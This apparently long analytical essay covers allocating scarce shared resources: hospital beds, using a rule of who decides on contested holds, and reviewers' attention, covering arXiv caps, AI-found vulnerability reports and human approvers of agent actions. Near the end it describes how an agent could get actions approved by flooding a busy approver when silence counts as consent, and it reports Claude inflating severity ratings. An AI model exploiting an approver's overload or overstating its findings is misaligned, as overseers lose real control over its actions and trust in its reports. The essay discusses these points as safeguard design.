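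The supply of usable beds is also hard to count. On four surgical floors at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, 116 of 129 beds are in shared rooms, so a free bed may be unsuitable because of the roommate's sex or an infection. Staffing also affects how many beds a hospital can use. *Barriers, Facilitators, and Strategies for Sustaining the Hospital-Wide “One Bed” Model*, a study of a Chinese hospital that pools beds across departments, reports that better access to beds could come with heavier nursing workloads and doubts about who was responsible for a patient. An agent that counted every empty bed as available would overestimate the hospital's capacity.

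### Beds held for patients still in surgery

The best evidence on reserving beds comes from Massachusetts General and involves no AI. In 2015, nurses there went through the day's planned operations each morning and reserved a bed for each patient who would need one. This reassured the surgical teams and gave the wards time to plan. It also left clean beds empty while the patients they were reserved for were still in surgery and other patients were ready to move.

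Braaksma, Copenhaver and colleagues, in *Evaluation and Implementation of a Just-In-Time Bed-Assignment Strategy*, counted 11,181 hours of this idle time in a year across 314 surgical beds, equivalent to only 1.3 beds standing empty all year. Yet the mismatch affected 53% of the patients waiting for a general bed after surgery, probably because the holds fell on weekdays, when the hospital was busiest.

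In early 2017 the hospital changed how it assigned beds on four floors. Bed managers began to assign only empty beds, and only to patients who were ready or nearly ready for them. Similar floors pooled their beds. Short-stay patients began to spend the night in the recovery unit unless they medically needed a ward bed, which roughly halved the number of short-stay patients in ward beds.

| Average | Before | After |
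|---|---|---|
| Wait for a bed, all patients | 4.33 hours | 3.25 hours |
| Wait for a bed, from the emergency department | 3.66 hours | 2.45 hours |
| Wait for a bed, from the recovery unit | 2.36 hours | 1.48 hours |
| Idle time of held beds, per weekday | 38.8 hours | 19.0 hours |

The overall wait fell by 25%, with a confidence interval from 4% to 41%. The comparison covers seven months before the changes and eleven weeks after them, so other causes may have contributed. In a simulation, the new assignment rule alone cut the average wait by 13%, while the short-stay change alone had no effect on it. Short-stay patients who still needed a ward bed after surgery waited longer than before, 5.3 hours on average, up from 2.8.

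A reversibility rule would have let an agent make all of those morning reservations. Under the rivalry rule, an agent could have reserved beds at seven o'clock if nobody else needed them, but it would have had to release them or ask to keep them once another patient was ready. However, at Massachusetts General the hospital's own allocators made the reservations. The rivalry rule determines who should decide. The allocators were the right people to do so but had decided badly, so the remedy was a better policy for assigning beds.

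### Software that recommends a bed

No hospital appears to have published results from an AI agent that assigns beds on its own. In the systems with published results, software forecasts, ranks or recommends, and staff assign the beds.

At Michigan Medicine's command centre, staff coordinate beds across its Ann Arbor hospitals, using an AI tool built in-house to help place patients. Two years after the centre opened, adults admitted through the emergency department got a bed assignment 37% faster, according to Gavin in *America doesn’t have enough hospital beds. This could help*. The hospitals also accepted 80% of the patients other hospitals asked to transfer, up from 70%. Michigan Medicine had also changed its discharge and transfer procedures, so it is unclear how much the AI tool contributed.

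The same doubt applies to most such centres. Varghese (2026), in *The CARE Framework*, reports that Johns Hopkins assigned beds to emergency patients 38% faster after opening its centre, but warns that such figures are not causal estimates. Some of what hospitals call AI in these centres may be simple predictive rules. Only 68 of 6,093 US hospitals have a fully working centre.

A prototype at Johns Hopkins called BedIQ comes closer to delegation. It scores the available beds for a waiting patient and recommends one, and a clinician approves the choice with a single click. The four physicians who designed it aim to automate about 75% of routine moves and send the most complex 25% to an expert, but they have not yet run a pilot. They count 207,275 hours of boarding a year at one Johns Hopkins hospital, or about 24 patients waiting at any moment.

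Other projects are further from assigning beds to real patients. NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes a comparison of three allocation methods in a virtual hospital. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran their admission forecasts offline, without influencing any bed assignments, according to Digital Health Insights. Kontakt.io sells a product called Patient Flow Agent, but HospiMedica's *AI Tool Promises to Reduce Length of Hospital Stays* (2026) describes it as predicting bottlenecks and coordinating discharges. The evidence for its benefits is the company's own claims.

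An ordinary algorithm already guides the queue for beds at one American teaching hospital with about 1,000 beds. It gives priority to whoever has waited longest and matches patients to suitable beds. Trained admitting staff oversee it, and a nurse can raise a patient's priority, for example if the patient has dementia and is at risk of delirium. Prucnal, Meeker and colleagues (2025) examined 22,291 admissions there in *Patterns in Duration of Emergency Department Boarding and Variation by Sociodemographic Factors*. Patients waited an average of 21 hours for a bed, and each additional patient in the queue was associated with another 25 minutes of waiting.

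### What waiting does to patients

Waiting for a bed is probably dangerous, but researchers have not settled how dangerous. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* covers 5.2 million patients admitted in England between 2016 and 2018. Deaths within 30 days rose steadily as time in the department increased from five hours to 12, the longest stay for which there was accurate data. There was one extra death for every 82 patients delayed beyond six to eight hours.

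A later English study, ONS's *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), includes patients who went home as well as those admitted. Allowing for age and other differences, the risk of dying within 30 days of leaving was more than twice as high after 12 hours in the department as after two. But The Independent reports that the statisticians had no data on overcrowding, and sicker patients may take longer to treat.

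Pooling smaller studies has not helped much. Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, combined 20 of them and found that 10.2% of patients admitted promptly died in hospital, against 4.8% of those in the four-hour wait group. The difference is more likely to come from hospitals admitting the sickest patients first than from any benefit of waiting, and the studies covered very different groups, from patients with appendicitis to the critically ill. Altamura and colleagues conclude that their figures establish neither a safe waiting time nor a cause.

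The English studies are a serious problem for a reversibility rule even if they overstate the effect, because cancelling a hold on a bed, like cancelling the meeting room booking, doesn't restore the lost time.

### One bed in a ward of twenty

How much harm a hold does depends on how busy the ward is. The Erlang loss formula, which the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang devised for telephone exchanges, gives an estimate. It assumes that patients arrive at random and go elsewhere if the ward is full. With c beds and an average demand of a beds (arrivals per day multiplied by the average stay in days), the proportion turned away is:

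B(c, a) = (aᶜ / c!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ/c!)

Taking one bed out of use raises that proportion, so the displacement in beds is:

a × [B(c − 1, a) − B(c, a)]

| | Average demand of 14 beds | Average demand of 19 beds |
|---|---|---|
| Turned away with 20 beds | 3.0% | 13.4% |
| Turned away with 19 beds | 4.4% | 16.3% |
| Demand displaced by removing one bed | 0.20 of a bed | 0.55 of a bed |
| Extra patients turned away, if stays average four days | One every 20 days | One every 7 days |

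The same bed therefore displaces nearly three times as much demand in the busier ward. Even there, an average of 3.5 of the 20 beds are empty, because more patients arrive on some days than on others.

An agent that put average demand into the displacement formula would wrongly conclude that removing a bed displaces nobody in either ward, because demand of 14 leaves six beds free and demand of 19 leaves one. The agent has to calculate displacement for each level of demand that may occur and then take the average.

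For a short hold, the current number of free beds matters more than the average. Suppose the quieter ward has one free bed at noon, and an agent holds it until 6 p.m. If stays average four days and end at random, the chance that a new patient arrives during the hold before anyone leaves is 37%. If six beds had been free at noon, the same hold would almost certainly not have displaced anyone.

A missing bed does more harm when patients wait for one instead of going elsewhere, as emergency patients usually do. With the same lengths of stay, a related formula for queues gives an average wait of 1.5 hours in the quieter ward, rising to 2.9 hours without the bed. In the busier ward, the average wait is already three days. Without the bed, patients would arrive as fast as the remaining 19 beds could take them, and the queue would grow without limit.

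### The European Union's high-risk list

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk, regardless of how full the hospital is. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks and design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a system that prioritizes emergency patients as high-risk. Systems that estimate healing time for room and bed management, or that schedule appointments, fall outside the triage category. No example covers holding or assigning a ward bed. Under a separate heading on public services, the guidelines also treat software that allocates limited home-care hours for a public authority as high-risk. By analogy, software that ranks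 patients for scarce beds in a public hospital might also be high-risk.

The law firm Osborne Clarke points out that, under the draft, one high-risk module makes the whole system high-risk. If a package both forecasts discharges and ranks emergency patients, all of it would be high-risk, including the forecasting.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Triage software that is high-risk because it is a medical device has until 2 August 2028. The Commission must publish final guidelines by August 2027. Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt unless they are significantly modified, although those meant for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's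 AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, a member of the European Parliament calls this exemption a loophole.

| Action | Reversibility rule | EU high-risk list, as drafted | Rivalry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate when a patient will be well enough to leave | Runs | Outside the triage category | Runs |
| Rank emergency patients when there is a bed for each | Runs | High-risk | Runs |
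| Rank emergency patients for too few beds, which then go out in that order | Runs | High-risk | Goes to the allocator |
| Hold a ward bed that nobody else needs | Runs | No example | Runs |
| Hold the last ward bed while another patient waits | Runs | No example | Goes to the allocator |

Of the three rules, only the rivalry rule covers the hold in the last row. But the second row shows why the European list applies regardless of occupancy. Software that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion can kill a patient even when the department is otherwise empty, and counting beds would not reveal that danger. A hospital would therefore need the weak form of the rivalry rule, with medical safety checks that apply at any level of demand.

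### Whose need comes first

Displacement cannot be used to decide who should get a scarce bed. If three patients are waiting for one bed, the displacement is one whoever gets it, even if their cases differ as follows. Patient A has waited 20 hours and is stable. Patient B arrived two hours ago and is in the most danger, but has a poor outlook even on a ward. Patient C has waited six hours and would gain most from ward treatment.

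The main principles of triage, the sorting of patients when there is too little care for all, give different answers.

| Principle | Who gets the bed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | A | It ignores need and favors people who can reach a hospital early |
| Sickest first | B | It may use the bed where it does little good |
| Greatest benefit | C | It relies on uncertain forecasts and can count against people with disabilities or chronic illness |
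| Lottery | Any of the three | It ignores medical differences that nearly everyone thinks matter |

Some schemes also favor younger patients, because they have lived fewer years, or people whose work others depend on, such as nurses in an epidemic. Both criteria are more controversial because they rank people by something other than their medical condition.

Hospitals mix these principles, but this does not always work as intended. Prucnal and colleagues studied a queue that is mainly first come, first served, with extra priority for clinical need. Yet patients whom triage nurses rated in the second most urgent of five classes waited 131 minutes longer than those in the third. One reason may be that complex patients need beds on particular wards, while simpler cases can go to a larger pool of beds.

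Language models don't offer a neutral way to choose between patients. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) had models divide the chance of getting the last treatment slot between two patients, with instructions to focus on clinical factors such as disease severity. A later message added that one patient had no dependents and the other was a primary caregiver. The models responded differently to the same facts depending on how the researchers had set up the exchange. A hospital would struggle to defend an allocation that depended on that setup.

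### A fair procedure

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin start from the fact that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about these principles. They conclude that an allocation should at least come from a fair procedure, and they set four conditions for one:

- Publicity: the decisions and the reasons for them are open to everyone they affect.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet health needs with limited resources.
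- Revision and appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: some form of regulation makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

Daniels and Sabin had in mind decisions that allow time for hearings, such as which treatments an insurer should cover. A patient on a trolley cannot wait for a hearing, but a hospital can still publish its rule for assigning beds, let a nurse challenge an assignment on the spot, and review the rule every few months.

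The queue in the teaching hospital meets part of this standard. Its criteria are explicit and mostly medical, and a nurse can intervene. But patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, waited 85 minutes longer than those with commercial insurance, even after Prucnal and colleagues adjusted for urgency and the type of bed. Insurance is not one of the criteria, and the cause of the gap is unclear. Publishing the rule would not have revealed the gap, so a hospital also has to measure how long different groups of patients wait.

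The rivalry rule needs a procedure like this because it leaves every hard case to the allocator. An agent could follow the rule perfectly and still refer the decision about each contested bed to an allocator who favored friends or private patients.

### Does the allocator have to be human?

The rivalry rule allows a mechanism, rather than a person, to allocate the resource, and on a GPU cluster one usually does. A hospital bed matters more than a place in a computing queue, so the case for having a person allocate beds is stronger.

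A person can notice what the record leaves out, such as a confused patient getting worse in a noisy corridor. A person can also listen to an objection, give reasons and take responsibility for a mistake. Software can print an explanation, but the hospital is still responsible for it.

Human allocators also have failings. Before the change at Massachusetts General, bed managers' rules for setting priorities were neither standardised nor documented, so a patient could hardly have appealed against them. People are also slow when many of them have to agree. The BedIQ team lists nine kinds of staff who may handle a single move, from the emergency physician to the transport team, and any one of them can stall it. A clinician who approves recommendations with one click all day may also stop reading them, and then no longer really decides who gets a bed.

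Daniels and Sabin's conditions require people to choose the principles, hear challenges and change the rule when it works badly, but not to choose each bed. Software could then give the next suitable bed to the next patient under a published rule, much as a scheduler assigns GPUs, and refer a case to a person when a nurse objects, the rule gives no clear answer, or someone wants to depart from it. BedIQ's designers intend a similar division of work, although nobody has yet shown that software can reliably pick out the difficult quarter of cases.

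Such a system is acceptable only if somebody on every shift can overrule it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, whose hospital uses AI to schedule staff. She asks not to work a certain shift, spends the week looking for anyone with the power to override the system, and works the shift after finding nobody.

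## The time of reviewers and approvers

A reviewer's attention is rivalrous because while they read one request, the others wait. For example, a hospital may have somebody on every shift who can overrule its bed-assignment software, but that person can look into only a limited number of complaints a night. Few organisations record how reviewers' attention is used. AI adds to the demand for it by producing papers, bug reports and permission requests faster than people can check them.

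### Limits on papers

arXiv, the largest preprint server, lets researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards and is in the right category. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit only two papers a calendar month and have only three active at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect from authors who use AI.

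| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the cap | 42,152 |

Submissions doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small group of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. Other authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Moderators used to limit such authors at their own discretion. The cap replaces that discretion with a share, in the sense of the rivalry rule, with arXiv as the allocator. Rejected papers count towards the limit, which suits a share of attention because a moderator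 has to look at a paper before rejecting it.

A reversibility rule would require an agent to check with the paper's author before posting, because an announced paper stays on the record. But the author wants the paper posted and has no authority over the moderators' time. A rule based on risk tiers would probably allow a harmless preprint through.

The October figure, from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), was a record. This doesn't prove the cap failed, because one month is a short trial and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. It may also have spread the moderators' time more evenly even as the total rose. But like Uber's limit on each employee, the cap can't hold down the total, since about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would match October.

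The cap also counts a paper only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having their members take turns submitting.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited each author to five submissions for 2027. According to the program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A limit on authors is harder to evade than a limit on submitters, like arXiv's. Ten people who sign all their papers together could post 20 a month on arXiv by taking turns submitting, but could send STOC only five. The drawback is that a student can't submit joint work with an adviser who has already submitted five papers.

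STOC also makes each submission public under its authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. The video adds work to each submission and is hard to make without understanding the paper. Even so, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as recent editions drew. Most authors were probably never near the limit of five.

### Reports of software flaws

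In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its AI models to look for security flaws in important software. Much of that software is open source, so anyone may use and inspect the code, and the maintainers who look after it are often volunteers. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported to them or plans to report. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown by Patrick Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck.

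| Ledger entries on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts 5,087 reports to 680 projects, of which maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why another count of patches is only 217. That count includes only entries with the status "fixed", while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The 629 is the better guide to how much safer the software is, but it covers only about one report in eight.

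Part of the backlog is simply new. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), 4,613 of the entries appeared after 8 September, and patches take time. But the number marked fixed rose by only 15 over the same eight weeks, although the ledger already held more than 2,000 older entries without a fix. (VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in a gloomy reading.)

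Anthropic agrees that people are the bottleneck. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them, and to seek agreement on the pace before sending a project large volumes. Maintainers can also request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

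The rivalry rule supports this arrangement. Maintainers decide how to spend their own time, and one who asks for every unchecked report has chosen to spend it that way. But the same policy also shortens deadlines. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 if it is not, instead of 90. A short deadline makes sense if attackers may soon find the same flaw, but it also pushes Anthropic's reports ahead of the maintainer's other planned work.

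A report can be correct and still displace more important work. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week for a project and needs eight of them to fix a critical flaw. Five new reports arrive, each taking an hour to assess. By the displacement formula, 8 + 5 − 10 = 3 hours of the critical work go undone. If all five reports describe real but trivial flaws, the software's users are less safe that week than if nobody had sent them.

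Duplicates are worse, because a second report of the same flaw takes time to review and adds nothing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that many of the findings Anthropic had reported turned out to duplicate its other findings.

AI could also relieve maintainers by writing the fixes, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious flaws. Only a small proportion of the patches closed every known line of attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but maintainers also have to review any patch they can't trust.

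### When approvers run out of time

Agent frameworks send risky or irreversible actions to a person for approval, and that person's time is as limited as a maintainer's. An approver who has 120 minutes a day and needs two minutes to judge a request properly can handle 60 requests a day. If 40 agents each send five requests a day, the approver receives 200.

| Response | Time per request | Requests waiting after five days |
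|---|---|---|
| Judge each request properly | 2 minutes | 700 |
| Answer all of them the same day | 36 seconds | 0 |
| Employ four approvers | 2 minutes | 0 |
| Let 140 a day run without approval | 2 minutes | 0 |

Once the approver is fully booked, every further request displaces another, even if each agent sends a modest five requests a day and none has done anything wrong.

Read literally, the rivalry rule is then circular, because asking for approval is itself a rivalrous action, so the agent would need approval to ask. The approver, or whoever manages the approver's time, could avoid this by giving each of the 40 agents a share of that time, such as three minutes a day, enough for three requests every two days.

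The approver's workload depends heavily on how the principal adopts the rivalry rule. Suppose 150 of the 200 requests are for low-risk uses of shared goods that nobody else wants at the time. If the rivalry rule overrides the approval requirement for those, the approver has 50 requests left and 20 minutes to spare. If the principal instead adds the rule to the existing checks, and it catches another 30 actions, the approver receives 230 requests.

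Most of the available figures measure delay, not mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much worse people judge when requests pile up. Glasswing offers an indirect comparison. As the number of findings grew beyond what outside firms could check, Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that check. VulnCheck blames this change for the results at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 reports from Anthropic whose details are public, curl's maintainer rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

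That is far from 94.2%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The firms' figure includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and curl is a single project. The comparison also covers only the quality of what reaches a reviewer, not how well a tired reviewer judges it.

Severity labels don't always help a reviewer decide what to read first, because an AI may give most findings a high rating. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

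Approval rates show very little about how carefully people review agents' permission requests. If the 3% that Claude Code's users reject is the right proportion, six of the 200 daily requests should be refused, and an approver who clicks "yes" to everything will be right 194 times. An approver who carefully reads only the first 60 will catch about two of the six. A company could measure the problem directly by slipping in test requests that should be refused and comparing how many the approver accepts on quiet and busy days.

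### Ways to ration attention

| Method | Whom it can shut out | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit per person | A lab with three papers ready, a student posting thesis chapters | By using other people's names |
| A fee for each request | People with little money, volunteers who report flaws | By being rich |
| Sorting by software | People whose work is unusual or poorly documented | By writing to please the software |
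| A share of the approver's time | Newcomers without a share, agents having a busy day | By splitting one agent into several |

Avasthi (2026) argues against a limit per person, saying that arXiv has blamed a small group of authors and then restricted everyone. A paper mill, a business that turns out papers in bulk, can rotate its submitters, while an honest lab that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back. The objection is fair, but identifying the bad authors takes the moderators' time that arXiv is trying to save. A uniform cap is crude but takes almost no effort to apply.

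Such a cap works only if extra identities are hard to get. Gault reports that in January arXiv began requiring new authors to find an endorser among existing ones. This makes creating extra identities harder, but it also keeps out researchers who don't know any existing authors. A company can start another agent in seconds, so any limit on agents' requests has to apply to the principal and cover all of its agents together.

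A fee shifts some of the cost of review to the sender and can pay for more reviewers, so it is the only one of the four methods that directly increases the supply of reviewers' time. Software projects have often done the reverse, paying outsiders for reports through bug bounties, which the Atlantic Council describes as struggling to keep pace. A project could instead ask for a deposit and return it if the flaw is real. Under that rule, senders would have lost at least 19 of 34 deposits at curl. The deposit might also deter a volunteer who has found something alarming but isn't sure what it is.

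Avasthi would prefer software to do most of the sorting. Papers whose claims link to data, code and a record of the work would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This saves attention only if the software can settle most cases without a person. arXiv already has a tool that flags doubtful submissions, which people then have to review. CERN Courier reports that the number of papers held for review has risen even faster than the rejection rate, which puts a heavy strain on staff and volunteers.

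Shares of an approver's time suit agents best, since an organisation knows which agents it runs and can count their requests. One of the two safeguards they need is a reserve for emergencies. If the shares add up to all 60 judgements, the approver has no time for an agent that discovers a live attack, so it would be wiser to divide 50 and keep ten back. Anthropic's disclosure policy makes a similar exception to the agreed pace for flaws that attackers are already using.

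The other safeguard is that an unanswered request must count as refused. If the system allowed an action after an hour without an answer, an agent could get anything approved by sending enough requests to keep the approver busy. Under the stricter rule, an agent that has used up its share must wait until the next day, even if its action would have been harmless.
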